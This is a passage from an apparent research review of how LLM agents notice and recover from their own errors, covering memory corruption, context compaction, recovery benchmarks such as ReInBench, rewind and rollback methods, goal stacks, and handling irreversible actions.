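An agent's memory can also preserve the mistake the agent is trying to correct. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, studied this in 15-turn conversations between a simulated user and a model that saved notes after each turn. At the third turn, they replaced the model's reply with one containing a false statement, for example about the user's plans or preferences. The error could then affect later replies through the saved notes or the user's next question.

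The false statement soon became rare in ordinary replies. One turn later, it appeared in 58% more of Qwen2.5-7B's replies than in clean conversations, but after 12 turns it appeared in only 4% more. It lasted longer in the notes, and the model often repeated it when asked about the fact directly. An evaluator who looked only at the ordinary replies could conclude that the model had corrected the error when it had only stopped mentioning it.

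The researchers then restored the correct version of the notes, the conversation or both, and measured how much less often the error appeared in answers to direct questions.

| Reduction in the remaining error | Conversation left as it was | Conversation restored |
|---|---|---|
| Notes left as they were | 0% | 27.5% |
| Notes restored | 70.2% | 98.3% |

The order of the two repairs makes almost no difference here. Restoring the notes removes 70.2% of the error when done first and 70.8% when done second. The repairs neither overlap much nor depend on each other, so it makes sense to say how much each contributes.

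This complete two-by-two experiment compares two places where an error can persist, rather than comparing memory with causal reasoning. The researchers also made the repairs, so the model never had to find the error. The two answer models had only 7 billion parameters each. For a larger agent, the result would mean that correcting the Lisbon itinerary isn't enough if the agent's notes still give the old arrival date.

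### When compression removes a decision

Long-running agents regularly lose parts of their history through compaction, in which the harness replaces older messages with something shorter, usually a summary. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines one coding session in which compaction changed what the agent did. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, had to stop stray spaces and line breaks from appearing when a user copied text with the mouse. It worked out that it could intercept the program's own copy function and decided to do so, but compaction removed that reasoning before the agent had written any code. The agent then told the user that the approach was impossible and built a workaround.

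Woolford and Suzuki saved the session just before the compaction and ran it forward many times.

| How the harness treated the history | Agent kept its earlier decision |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 runs |
| All visible messages kept, tool calls shortened | 24 of 35 |
| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| Automatic digest, with only recent messages kept | 12 of 35 |

Every run started from the same point, so this is strong evidence that losing the history caused agents to abandon the decision. (The run without compaction used a slightly different configuration of the model to fit the longer history, but the researchers expected that to work against it.)

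The memory loss then led to a failure of reasoning. Most agents that changed course had come to believe that they could not reach the copy function. Six of the 15 agents with their full history raised similar doubts, but all six resolved them in favor of the original plan. After compaction, agents raised the same doubts again without the reasoning that had resolved them. In five runs that used a summary, the agent kept claiming that it could not reach the function, even after finding that its code would receive the object containing it. The agent no longer had the conclusion it had previously drawn from that fact.

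Agents often had to reread the program's code to recover the plan, and what they expected to find seems to have affected whether they kept it. Among agents that had already restated the plan when they reread the main file, 65 of 76 kept it, compared with 38 of 86 among those that hadn't. Agents weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so restating the plan may not explain the whole difference.

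Agents didn't always need the exact statement of a decision to keep it. Another version of the method preserved all visible messages, but agents couldn't recover their earlier private reasoning. They kept the decision in 40 of 70 runs, compared with 25 of 70 for the summary and digest combined. Many agents could apparently infer the decision from the messages and tool calls that followed it. With GPT-6.1 Terra, agents kept the decision in 14 of 20 runs under this version and in none of 20 with a summary.

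Summaries can also add false evidence. Some agents treated a summary's claim that an approach was impossible as something they had confirmed themselves. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes summaries that correctly recorded a failed test but kept the wrong diagnosis. In one case, a summary presented an old database failure as current, although a later test had passed, and the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed.

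How much an agent loses without its interaction history depends on what it can look up again. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), coding agents could continue fairly well from the saved files alone. In search tasks, where most of the evidence and progress was in the context, agents benefited much more from a summary. The Lisbon agent could look up its booking on the hotel's site, but its reason for choosing a non-refundable room might exist only in its history.

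Woolford and Suzuki's experiment shows that giving an agent back only the facts may not restore what it knew, because it may also have lost the conclusions it drew from them. The experiment doesn't measure how well agents trace failures, because it covered only one session and the decision the agent lost was a good one.

### What a clean test needs

A clean test would start four copies of an agent from the same failed run, with the early steps removed from the context. One copy would be told what happened in those steps, one how the steps depended on each other, one both, and one neither. The facts and the links have to be kept separate. Suppose the agent took the date for a car booking from an earlier hotel booking. Restating only the hotel booking would reveal that it matters, so the researchers should restate every early step. Explaining that the car's date came from the hotel booking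 would restate part of the facts, so they could give the links by number instead, such as "step 3 used the result of step 2", without describing either step.

The copies that don't receive an aid should get irrelevant text of similar length, since a longer prompt alone can change performance. The researchers should also ask each copy directly what it did at the early steps, as Xiao and colleagues did with their false statements, to check that manipulating memory worked. They would then score separately whether the agent names the right decision and whether it repairs the plan, and repeat the test with different delays and depths.

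Moharir and colleagues come closest to testing all four conditions, but their models only read the records. Woolford and Suzuki tested a working agent on one of its own decisions, but varied only what the agent could remember. Huang and Lim have suitable measures of delay and depth, and their agents carry out repairs. Completing their grid and adding the two aids would therefore bring their experiment close to a clean test.

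The experiment would need a fairly large sample. The 25-point combined effect in the invented example would have a margin of error of about 22 points with 60 independent runs in each of the four conditions, and about 12 points with 200 runs in each.

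## Observed recovery in ordinary agent runs and deployed systems

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted an error, chose tasks that contained a trap, or restarted agents from a failure they had picked. These designs help separate causes, but they don't show how often agents recover from the mistakes they make in ordinary work. To find that out, researchers read records of runs in which nobody interfered and check what happened after each mistake.

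The most detailed record of this kind is ReInBench, a dataset that Duan and colleagues published in October 2026. It contains traces of 1,259 agent runs, in which they found 1,403 errors. In 986 of the runs, agents used desktop programs, for example to edit spreadsheets or move information between applications. These agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. In the other 273 runs, a different agent, built on GPT-5, did tasks on websites. The four models came out between early 2025 and early 2026, so none is close to the best models of late 2026.

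### How ReInBench marks a recovery

The annotators marked up to three points for each error. Onset is the step where the error first appears in the trace. Recognition is the first step where the agent shows that it has identified the error, by saying so or by trying to correct it. Recovery is the first step where the recorded state meets a criterion written for that error.

In the flight search described in the first section, onset was at step 3, recognition at step 5 and recovery at step 8. Either returning to an earlier state or finding another valid route counts as recovery. All repair attempts up to the one that works belong to the same error, but an error that returns after a confirmed recovery counts as a new one.

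Two models labeled the traces independently, and three researchers then checked every label. The researchers could see what the models had written, which may have influenced their judgments.

### How often and how quickly agents recovered

| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Errors the agent resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 268 (45.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 226 (65.9%) |
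| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 165 (60.9%) |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 66 (32.8%) |

Agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors, including 54.8% of those on desktop tasks and 32.8% of those on Web tasks. This gap doesn't show that recovery is harder on the Web, because the Web runs used a different model and agent. Their records also contain no screenshots, so annotators had less evidence to confirm a recovery.

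The two Claude models are easier to compare because they used the same kind of agent on largely the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left 1.05 errors unresolved per run, and Sonnet 4.5 left 0.35. Most of that improvement came from making fewer errors. Errors per run fell by almost half, from 1.93 to 1.01, while the share left unresolved fell from 54% to 34%. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Sonnet 4.5 recovered more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64.4% against 43.8%), so the mix of tasks can't explain the difference in recovery.

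The median time from the onset of an error to recovery was two steps on desktop tasks and three on Web tasks. Agents typically recognized the error about one step after onset. When desktop agents visibly recognized an error, they resolved it within two more steps in 73.3% of the recovered cases. The slowest recovery took 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on Web tasks.

A typical recovery in ReInBench therefore concerns something the agent has just done, whereas the Lisbon agent sees the first sign of trouble seven steps after booking the hotel. A slow recovery doesn't necessarily mean that the agent traced a failure far back, because it may have noticed the error at once and then spent dozens of steps on repairs that didn't work. The medians also exclude errors that agents never resolved, many of which may have had delayed consequences.

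As the first section noted, 172 of the 725 recoveries (24%) had no identifiable moment of recognition. Agents visibly recognized and resolved the other 553, or 39% of all errors. They traced a failure to its source less often than that, since a corrective action counts as recognition whether or not the agent worked out which decision was at fault.

### Recovery and finishing the task

Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they resolved every error, 18.0% of those where they resolved only some, and 20.6% of those where they resolved none. An agent can complete the task with an error unresolved because ReInBench includes errors that don't always cause failure.

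It is tempting to conclude that full recovery triples the chance of success, but the difficulty of the tasks could produce the same pattern. Suppose that half the runs are on easy tasks, which agents complete 70% of the time, and half are on hard tasks, which they complete 10% of the time. In this example, resolving errors has no effect on completion. Suppose also that agents resolve all their errors in 80% of the easy runs and 20% of the hard ones. The completion rates would then be:

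all errors resolved: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%

some or all errors unresolved: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10% = 22%

These rates are close to the real ones, even though recovery makes no difference here. In practice, recovery must rescue some runs, since an agent can't find a flight if it keeps typing the airport into the wrong field. Measuring how many would require starting copies of an agent from the same error and resolving it for only some of them. Selection may also explain why partial recovery looks no better than none. Partial recovery requires at least two errors, one resolved and one not, so that group excludes every run with a single mistake.

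Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from recovering. After resolving one error, agents resolved 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. However, this comparison includes only cases where the agent resolved the first error, so the later errors of the same type were of a type it could already handle. A fairer baseline would be later errors that followed an unresolved error of the same type. Repeating an error also shows that the agent had not learned to avoid it, even if it had learned to fix it.

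Whether an agent will recover is partly predictable when the error occurs. Duan and colleagues built a predictor, ReCoF, that uses the task and up to five steps ending with the error. It combines classifiers trained on earlier errors with a language model's judgment of the current one. On new desktop tasks, it was right about 73.8% of errors by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.5% by Sonnet 4.5 and 77.1% by Kimi K2.5. The published results imply that always predicting recovery would have been right for about 56%, 63% and 67%, respectively. For Sonnet 4.5, asking a language model alone was almost as accurate as ReCoF, at 76.2%.

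Such predictions could help a supervisor decide when to intervene. But the researchers gave ReCoF the location of each error, which a system monitoring a live run would have to find first. They also didn't test whether intervening based on its predictions improved results.

### Restoring an earlier state

ReInBench accepts any route out of an error. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang and colleagues test whether an agent returns the computer to its state before the error. They cause the errors by deliberately steering the agent off course, but in one version of the test they don't tell it to go back.

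The researchers start with a run in which the agent completed its task, and keep it only if repeating exactly the same actions succeeds three times in a row. They then return to a point in the middle of that run and have the same model take one or more wrong steps. The agent then gets at most ten more steps, after which the researchers replay the rest of the original actions from where it ended up. They count the earlier state as restored only if this replay completes the task and the screen nearly matches the original screenshot. The screenshot comparison can reveal an open window that didn't stop the replay from succeeding.

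The five models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from early 2026, and three smaller open models. Without instructions to go back, even the two strongest rarely restored the earlier state, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that they seldom tried. When the researchers told the agents to go back and showed them the screen to return to, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average. Agents evidently can undo some of their actions but don't do so by default. But the researchers had told them that something had gone wrong and how far back to go, so the agents only had to carry out the return.

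The low rate without instructions may understate how often agents recover. If an agent bolds the wrong paragraph, corrects it, and moves on to the next part of the task, it has recovered, but this test counts a failure because the screen no longer matches the target. An agent that fixes its mistakes while continuing the task can therefore do well in ReInBench and badly here.

Restoring the exact state also brought little benefit in ordinary desktop tasks. Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.8% of tasks with a recovery procedure and 70.3% without one, while EvoCUA-32B completed 51.6% with it and 54.9% without. Each figure averages only two runs, and the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Incomplete restoration can do harm. In one case, a terminal window covered the restored screen, and the agent tried to scroll through a font menu that was no longer open.

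### When the environment points out the mistake

Rahman and colleagues studied recovery in 2,518 ordinary runs, mostly software and terminal work from existing collections of traces. The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families. The researchers used Traverse's narrow definition of a mistake and counted an agent as recovered only if it still solved the task. By that stricter standard, agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

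In 38.5% of these runs, the agent never acknowledged its first mistake. When agents did notice, they were usually reacting to an error message. They caught the mistake without one in only about one run in seven.

The two main kinds of work were fixing software and working in a terminal. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, which the terminal tasks provided less of. In software work, a failing test exposes the mistake and a passing test confirms the repair, so an agent can recover without having doubted its earlier decision.

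That explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in difficulty and other ways, and nobody removed the tests to see whether recovery fell. Timing may also matter. By about step 12, half of the failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated had passed the point after which the agent made no correct repair. The first outward sign of failure typically came around step 16, so an agent that waits for one may be too late. But the annotators identified that point of no repair in hindsight, and a better agent might still have found a repair after it. All seven models in that study date from 2025.

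In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested six models that were current in October 2026 on 150 tasks based on missions in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, such as driving to a destination or escaping the police. They identified the first error in 565 of 900 runs and checked the ten decisions after each one. They counted an agent as recovered if it completed the task within those ten decisions or made renewed progress on two steps in a row. Agents recovered from 179 of the errors, or 31.7%.

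Recovery rates differed widely between models. GPT-6 Astra recovered from 65.7% of its first errors and GPT-6.1 Sol from 49.3%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B each recovered from between 22% and 26% of theirs. The models made different errors, so part of the gap may be due to some errors being harder to recover from.

Most of these errors have little to do with earlier decisions. Almost two thirds were control errors, such as steering too far or braking too late, and agents recovered from 36% of them. The 96 planning errors are more relevant here, and agents recovered from 30% of those. In one, GPT-6 Astra got out of a car that the mission required, then walked back, got in again and drove on. Agents did worst when they had misread the scene, recovering from 20% of such errors. This fits LEAF's robot tasks, in which agents often kept acting on a wrong belief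 about an object.

The ten-decision limit excludes slow recoveries, and Chen and colleagues counted a case as a failure if the recording ended before the outcome was clear. The true recovery rate could therefore be higher. The ten-decision limit also means that GTAGym can't show whether agents trace a failure to a decision made much earlier in the run.

### Rejected commands and forgotten locks

In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 14 recent models play a survival game for seven hours. Each model controlled a character that had to find food, make tools, build a shelter and explore dungeons. The character's early actions affected what it could do later. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and all used the same harness.

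The agents nearly always overcame problems that the game reported. Every character that began to starve eventually found food, and every agent whose building site the game rejected eventually found a valid one. Some succeeded mainly by persistence. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, for example, received 468 rejections for invalid sites. The benchmark gives the same credit to an agent that understands the first rejection and one that keeps trying until something works, so eventual success is weak evidence that an agent diagnosed the problem.

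Agents were much less reliable when the game didn't report a problem. Five of them finished all 37 pieces of a shelter, which took hundreds of actions. The guide they had read also described a door lock that required only two pieces of wood and one stone. Three of the five installed it, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other activities when the counter reached 37 out of 37. Similarly, 12 of the 14 agents filled at most two of their five equipment slots, and many then made little progress in the dungeons.

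The contrast resembles the one Kraishan found between explicit errors and plausible wrong values, but here the models are newer and the problems arose on their own. The evidence about recovery is weaker, though, because each model played only once and agents could choose their own goals, so leaving out the lock may have been a matter of priorities. The results also don't link any later loss to the missing lock. Still, an agent that treats a completed counter as proof that the job is done has no reason to look back for what it left out.

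### Recovery in deployed systems

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026. Most of the session records don't identify the agent's model. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done.

The logs showed a resolution in only 9.3% of these episodes, and 91.5% of those resolutions came after the developer explicitly corrected the agent. Fewer than 1% of episodes therefore show a resolution without such a correction. An episode entered the data only if the developer complained, so this figure excludes mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone objected, and it is not a rate of self-recovery. A developer may also have fixed the problem by hand, which the conversation wouldn't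 show.

Help can come from software instead of a person. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches a coding assistant used by thousands of developers and sends it a short correction when it seems to be going wrong. About 90% of conversations that needed a single correction recovered. This is assisted recovery, and the figure doesn't show how many would have recovered anyway. In ReInBench, agents resolved about half their errors with no help. *Wink* also compares live use with and without the system, and reports that the system reduced failed tool calls and the number of times engineers had to step in.

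Many deployed agents also have recovery tools, such as an undo command or a way to resume an interrupted run. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviewed the public evidence on such tools in 50 systems up to November 9, 2026. Of these, 38 were harnesses and other software for running agents, and 12 were research systems. The review found 128 reports of someone using a recovery tool in real work, none of them from the research systems.

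| Recovery tool | Reports | Run fully recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved point | 27 | 1 |
| Undo or rollback | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs of the run | 25 | 7 |
| All tools, including retries, automatic checks and sandboxes | 128 | 19 |

Another 54 reports describe a partial recovery, 45 a failure, and 10 an unclear result. In one failure, a user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit by the agent and lost some of their own unsaved work in the process. In another, the undo command in Kilo Code reversed the main agent's edits but not those of the other agents that the main agent had started.

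These numbers are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users is posts on GitHub's issue pages, where people usually write because something has broken. Hapuarachchi also recorded only one result for each tool in each system, so an undo command that worked thousands of times could appear in the data as a single failure.

The review is also more informative about the tools than about the models using them, and it doesn't separate results by model. In the Aider case, the user noticed the bad edit and decided to undo it. Logs had the best record, with no outright failures, because people could read them to find what had gone wrong and fix it themselves. In such cases, a person did the diagnosis that the agent would have to do in self-recovery.

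Saved points and undo commands mostly restore files and settings on the user's own machine. None of the 38 systems offers a general way to offset an agent's actions in outside services, for example by canceling a booking or refunding a payment. Some research systems built for rollback can do this, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone doing so in real work. The Lisbon agent could restore its draft itinerary from a saved copy, but it would have to work out how to change the hotel booking.

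## Studies that train or equip agents to go back

If an agent starts recovering once researchers add a rewind command or a record of its goals, it probably lacked what they added. This inference is weaker when the addition also gives the agent more attempts or computation, since repeated sampling alone turns many failures into successes. In a fair test, researchers give the unaided agent the same number of attempts and amount of computation, then remove parts of the new system one at a time to see which matter.

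### Training on mistakes followed by corrections

Agents usually learn from records of successful runs, which show them few mistakes to recover from. In *Agent-R*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built training examples that contain mistakes. They had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, explore many branches of the same task, which produced pairs of runs that began identically and then split into a bad one and a good one. The model read the bad run and marked the first action it judged wrong. The researchers cut the run there, inserted a sentence admitting the mistake, and continued with the good run from the point where the two had split. They then trained the model to produce the admission and the good actions, but not the mistakes before them.

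To test recovery, Yuan and colleagues took runs that the untrained model had failed, cut them at a random step, and had differently trained versions of the model continue from there. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are averaged across three text environments (shopping, science experiments and crafting).

| Training examples | Score when continuing a failed run |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 10.8 |
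| Good run joined to the end of the bad one | 35.7 |
| Good run joined at the first error the model noticed | 46.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on examples that contained any correction, and correcting early added another 11 points. The model evidently lacked practice in recovering from errors, which successful runs had not provided. GPT-4o scored 22.6 without such training.

The test measures recovery only loosely, because a random cut can fall before the decisive error and leave the agent with nothing to undo. The good half of each training example also comes from a branch in which the mistake never happened. For the Lisbon trip, the training text would show the agent booking the hotel, admitting the mistake, and then searching for flights as if it had never booked the room. Such examples teach an agent to change course but give it no practice in undoing the effects of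 its mistakes.

### A rewind command and a note from the failed branch

In October 2026, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back to Move Forward*, let agents return the environment itself to an earlier state. Their system, ReTRAIL, works in four steps:

1. The agent decides that its current branch is unlikely to succeed.
2. It picks an earlier state to return to.
3. It writes a short note on what the abandoned branch revealed.
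4. It continues from the earlier state with the note, while the abandoned steps disappear from its history.

Training rewards the agent for good continuations, and rewards a note when the new branch gets further than the one it replaced.

All the agents below started from Qwen3-4B, a small model, and had 60 model calls per task, including the calls that wrote notes. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't retrieve a box stuck in a corner. An agent with three attempts could also go back after a fatal move.

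| Success rate | MineSweeper: no rewind | MineSweeper: rewind | MineSweeper: three attempts | Sokoban: no rewind | Sokoban: rewind | Sokoban: three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 54.6% | 51.6% | 60.8% | 70.3% | 68.9% | 82.8% |
| Trained to learn across attempts (LaMer) | 55.4% | 57.2% | 70.8% | 72.1% | 70.5% | 83.3% |
| ReTRAIL | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |

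Agents that had not trained with the rewind command used it badly. They gained little from having it and often did slightly worse than without it. Every agent had the same number of calls, so extra computation can't explain ReTRAIL's advantage.

The note mattered mainly across attempts. When Ye and colleagues replaced it with the full record of the abandoned branch, success within three attempts fell from 95.3% to 69.7% in MineSweeper and from 93.7% to 87.2% in Sokoban. This agrees with the coding experiments, in which agents did best when given the evidence from a failure without the failed attempt itself. MineSweeper makes the method look better than it is, though, because a fatal move shows the agent where a mine is. Sokoban is a better test of whether an agent can trace a failure to an earlier choice, since the whole board is visible from the start. Even in Sokoban, success rates don't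 show whether the agent went back to the push that caused the problem or only far enough to get around it.

*Rollback-Induced Reflection*, a method from Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, needs no training and doesn't require the agent to name the exact faulty step, which they consider unreliable in a single reading. A model first picks a stretch of the run that probably contains the cause. It then compares the saved points, or checkpoints, within that stretch:

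restore point = the latest checkpoint in the stretch at which the cause of the failure is absent

In the Lisbon trace, every checkpoint after step 2 includes the hotel booking, so the rule selects the checkpoint just before the booking. An earlier checkpoint would also work but would needlessly discard the hotel search. The method also keeps what the agent remembers that is still true after a rollback, such as the last flight landing on June 11, and removes what is no longer true, such as "the hotel is booked". With limits on both model calls and rollbacks, the method raised average success on three benchmarks by up to 6.57 percentage points.

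*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a rewind command on stronger models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Each of its 82 engineering tasks has a hidden list of requirements, and after every submission the agent learns the first one it has not met. To rewind, the agent chooses a checkpoint. The system then restores the files and context from that point and adds a summary of the abandoned attempt to the context. Both models finished more tasks with the rewind command than by continuing from the current state or starting over with lessons from earlier attempts.

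The comparison with starting over is more informative because both methods give the agent a clean state and a memory of past failures, but only rewinding keeps the good work done before the mistake. However, Zhuang and colleagues set no limit on steps or tokens. They stopped a run only after five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement, so agents with the rewind command may also have used more computation.

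Both GPT models benefited from this command without having trained with it, unlike most of the small models in Ye and colleagues' tests. Stronger models may therefore need only the tool, without training in how to use it. In the engineering tasks, however, the agent also received feedback on which requirement it had missed, so it didn't have to notice the problem itself and had fewer possible causes to consider.

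### An explicit record of goals

An agent might also fail to recover because its history doesn't record what it is currently trying to do and why. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, a stack of goals with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. Before the agent acts on a new goal, and again after a failure or an important change, the model checks whether the goal still serves the task and whether it is possible right now. If a prerequisite is missing, the system adds that prerequisite to the top of the stack. If the goal no longer serves the task, the system drops it and returns to the goal below.

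After two failures in a row on the same goal, the model also has to classify the cause as a missing prerequisite, a bad breakdown of the task, a temporary fault, or a dead end. Each answer triggers a fixed response. For example, a temporary fault leads to a retry, and a bad breakdown of the task leads back to the goal below.

In one task, the agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app, and its first call failed because it had not logged in. The ordinary agent kept making unauthorized calls and login attempts with badly formed arguments until it ran out of steps. The agent with the goal stack added "log in" as a goal, completed it, and made the payments.

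The table gives success on the 417 harder tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in simulated apps.

| | Ordinary agent | Full system | Without the checks | Without the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.6% | 30.7% | 28.1% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 31.7% | 29.5% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 60.0% | 52.5% | 51.6% |

For the small Qwen model, either part alone produced most of the gain. The other two models did worse with only one part than with no goal stack, and GPT-4o completed only six more tasks with the full system. Lacking a record of goals therefore seems to have hurt the weakest model badly and the others only slightly. The system also doubled Qwen's token use per task, from about 223,000 to 449,000, and Liu and colleagues didn't test an ordinary agent with that many tokens.

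The agents rarely used the stack to reconsider a decision. On these tasks they added a missing prerequisite, such as the login, in 65% to 94% of runs, but went back to an earlier goal in only 8% to 27%. Returning to an earlier goal also changes only the plan, so the Lisbon agent could go back to "arrange the trip" but would still have the hotel booking.

### Evidence shared between possible repairs

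BeliefWeaver, Wu and colleagues' system for ranking possible repairs, addresses failures in which one cause affects several branches. Suppose a program's output is wrong, and the agent has two candidate repairs that both assume the input file is intact. An agent that simply backtracks may try one and then the other. BeliefWeaver first runs a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of the environment, and a model judges whether the result fits the explanation behind each repair. Only repairs whose explanation fits can go ahead, so evidence of a damaged file would rule out both. If the agent tries a repair and the test score doesn't improve, the system rolls the environment back.

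Wu and colleagues built the system in stages and tested each version on 113 terminal tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every version started from the same checkpoint and had the same remaining budget for the agent's own work.

| | Final score | Extra controller calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent simply continues | 48.6% | 0 |
| With checkpoints and rollback | 51.5% | 7.9 |
| With diagnostic commands as well | 49.8% | 9.1 |
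| Full system | 53.7% | 33.4 |

Checkpoints and rollback alone account for 2.9 of the 5.1 points. The remaining 2.2 points are a small difference for 113 tasks, and the full system made about four times as many controller calls. The matched budget doesn't count those calls, so the result doesn't show that ranking repairs is a better use of computation than further attempts. Diagnostic commands seem to have helped only when the system also used their results to choose among repairs.

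The gain was also smallest on the benchmark with the longest tasks, where the score rose from 12.3% to 14.8%. That benchmark returns only a score, not a list of failed tests, so either the length of the tasks or the limited feedback could explain the small gain.

### Diagnosis only after progress stalls

Careful diagnosis at every step would take a lot of computation and could interrupt work that is going well. *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing* (Kadu and Krishnan, 2026; workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference) presents a two-speed design. A model scores the agent's progress after each step from 0 to 10. Normally, the system makes a small adjustment to the agent's instructions every three steps. Five low scores in a row trigger a causal diagnosis and a new plan, which the system then leaves alone for five steps so that small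 adjustments don't disrupt it.

In their example, an agent looking for a mug opens one cabinet after another. Small adjustments only lead it to more cabinets. The diagnosis is that it has been searching containers when the mug is on an open surface.

On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, the design raised GPT-5's success rate from 46.3% to 88.1% and that of the much smaller Qwen-3-8B from 35.1% to 75.4%. These are among the largest gains in any recovery study, but the unaided agents used far less computation. Kadu and Krishnan also tested Qwen with other methods that make many calls per task.

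| Qwen-3-8B | Model calls per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided agent | not given | 35.1% |
| Self-Refine (criticize and rewrite) | about 55 | 68.7% |
| Tree of Thoughts (search over lines of reasoning) | about 100 | 69.7% |
| LATS (tree search over actions) | about 140 | 72.7% |
| Two-speed design | about 100 | 75.4% |

The two-speed design gained 40.3 points, while Self-Refine gained 33.6 with about half as many calls. The two-speed design beat LATS by 2.7 points with fewer calls. Each of the older methods also saw a worked example, which the two-speed agent did not, so the comparison doesn't entirely favor the older methods.

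No such comparison was made for GPT-5, and its starting score looks low. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary agent using the older GPT-4o completed 85.1% of what appears to be the same set of tasks. The prompts differed, so part of GPT-5's 42-point gain may reflect a weak initial setup.

By July 2026, Kadu and Krishnan had also not yet tested their main idea, triggering the diagnosis after a stall, against triggering it at fixed intervals or at random. Their results show that the method as a whole works, but not that it works because it waits for a stall. In the mug search, the agent also had nothing to undo, since opening the wrong cabinets had done no harm.

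### Actions that cannot be undone

Rewinding works on game boards and files because the system controls them, but an agent working for a user also sends messages and spends money. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls an action compensatable if a further action can offset its effects, as when a correction follows a mistaken notice. It classes deleting an archive or completing a financial settlement as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* also counts an action as irreversible if offsetting it would cost too much. By that standard, the Lisbon agent can compensate for the airport car booking by moving it to June 11, but the €300 for the hotel is probably gone.

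Databases have long handled such cases with sagas. A saga breaks a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that reverses its effects. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies this idea to agents. It warns against relying on a language model to work out which operation reverses which and what inputs it needs, because the model may invent them.

Tools rarely supply this information. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can carry a label indicating that it only reads data or that it may be destructive. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these labels don't directly name the action that would reverse the tool's effect, who may take that action, what it would cost, or how long it remains possible. For example, an agent could learn that a hotel booking changes something, but not that cancellation is free until noon.

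A partial rollback can be worse than none. If a system restores an agent's context to a point before it booked a hotel, but the booking still exists, the agent may book a second room. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes this risk of repeating actions after a restart, and found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any way to roll back. AgentRewind restores only the files in its workspace, so the effects of requests to outside services remain. Its note from the abandoned attempt could warn the agent about those requests, but only if the agent mentioned them when writing it. These limits make it less surprising that few user reports of undo commands describe a full recovery.

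### When later work depends on the step

Even when a system can reverse an action, doing so may be unsafe if later actions depended on it. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks three people's calendars, proposes times, and then sends invitations. The calendar data turns out to be out of date. The system can easily restore the state before the calendar check and repeat the check, but the invitations have already gone out, and the new list of proposed times may not include the time in the invitations.

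DART allows a local rollback only if it can identify the part of the task that failed, has a checkpoint within that part, and passes two further tests:

- No completed later work has used the result that the rollback would remove.
- The rules for that kind of action permit reversing its effects.

DART then restores the latest checkpoint that qualifies. If none does, it blocks the rollback and reruns the whole task. The first test uses the same kind of record as dependency-directed backtracking, but uses it to decide whether going back is safe rather than to locate the fault. In the Lisbon example, DART would not undo the hotel booking alone because the airport car depends on it.

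Yang and colleagues compared this with the built-in checkpoints of LangGraph, a common framework for building agents. In scheduling tasks where later work was already complete, restoring a LangGraph checkpoint never succeeded. DART succeeded every time and repeated one action, compared with about 25 for a full rerun. In an audit of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, and the researchers judged all 47 decisions correct. When they switched off the test for later work, rollbacks invalidated one or two completed steps in each of the three kinds of task.

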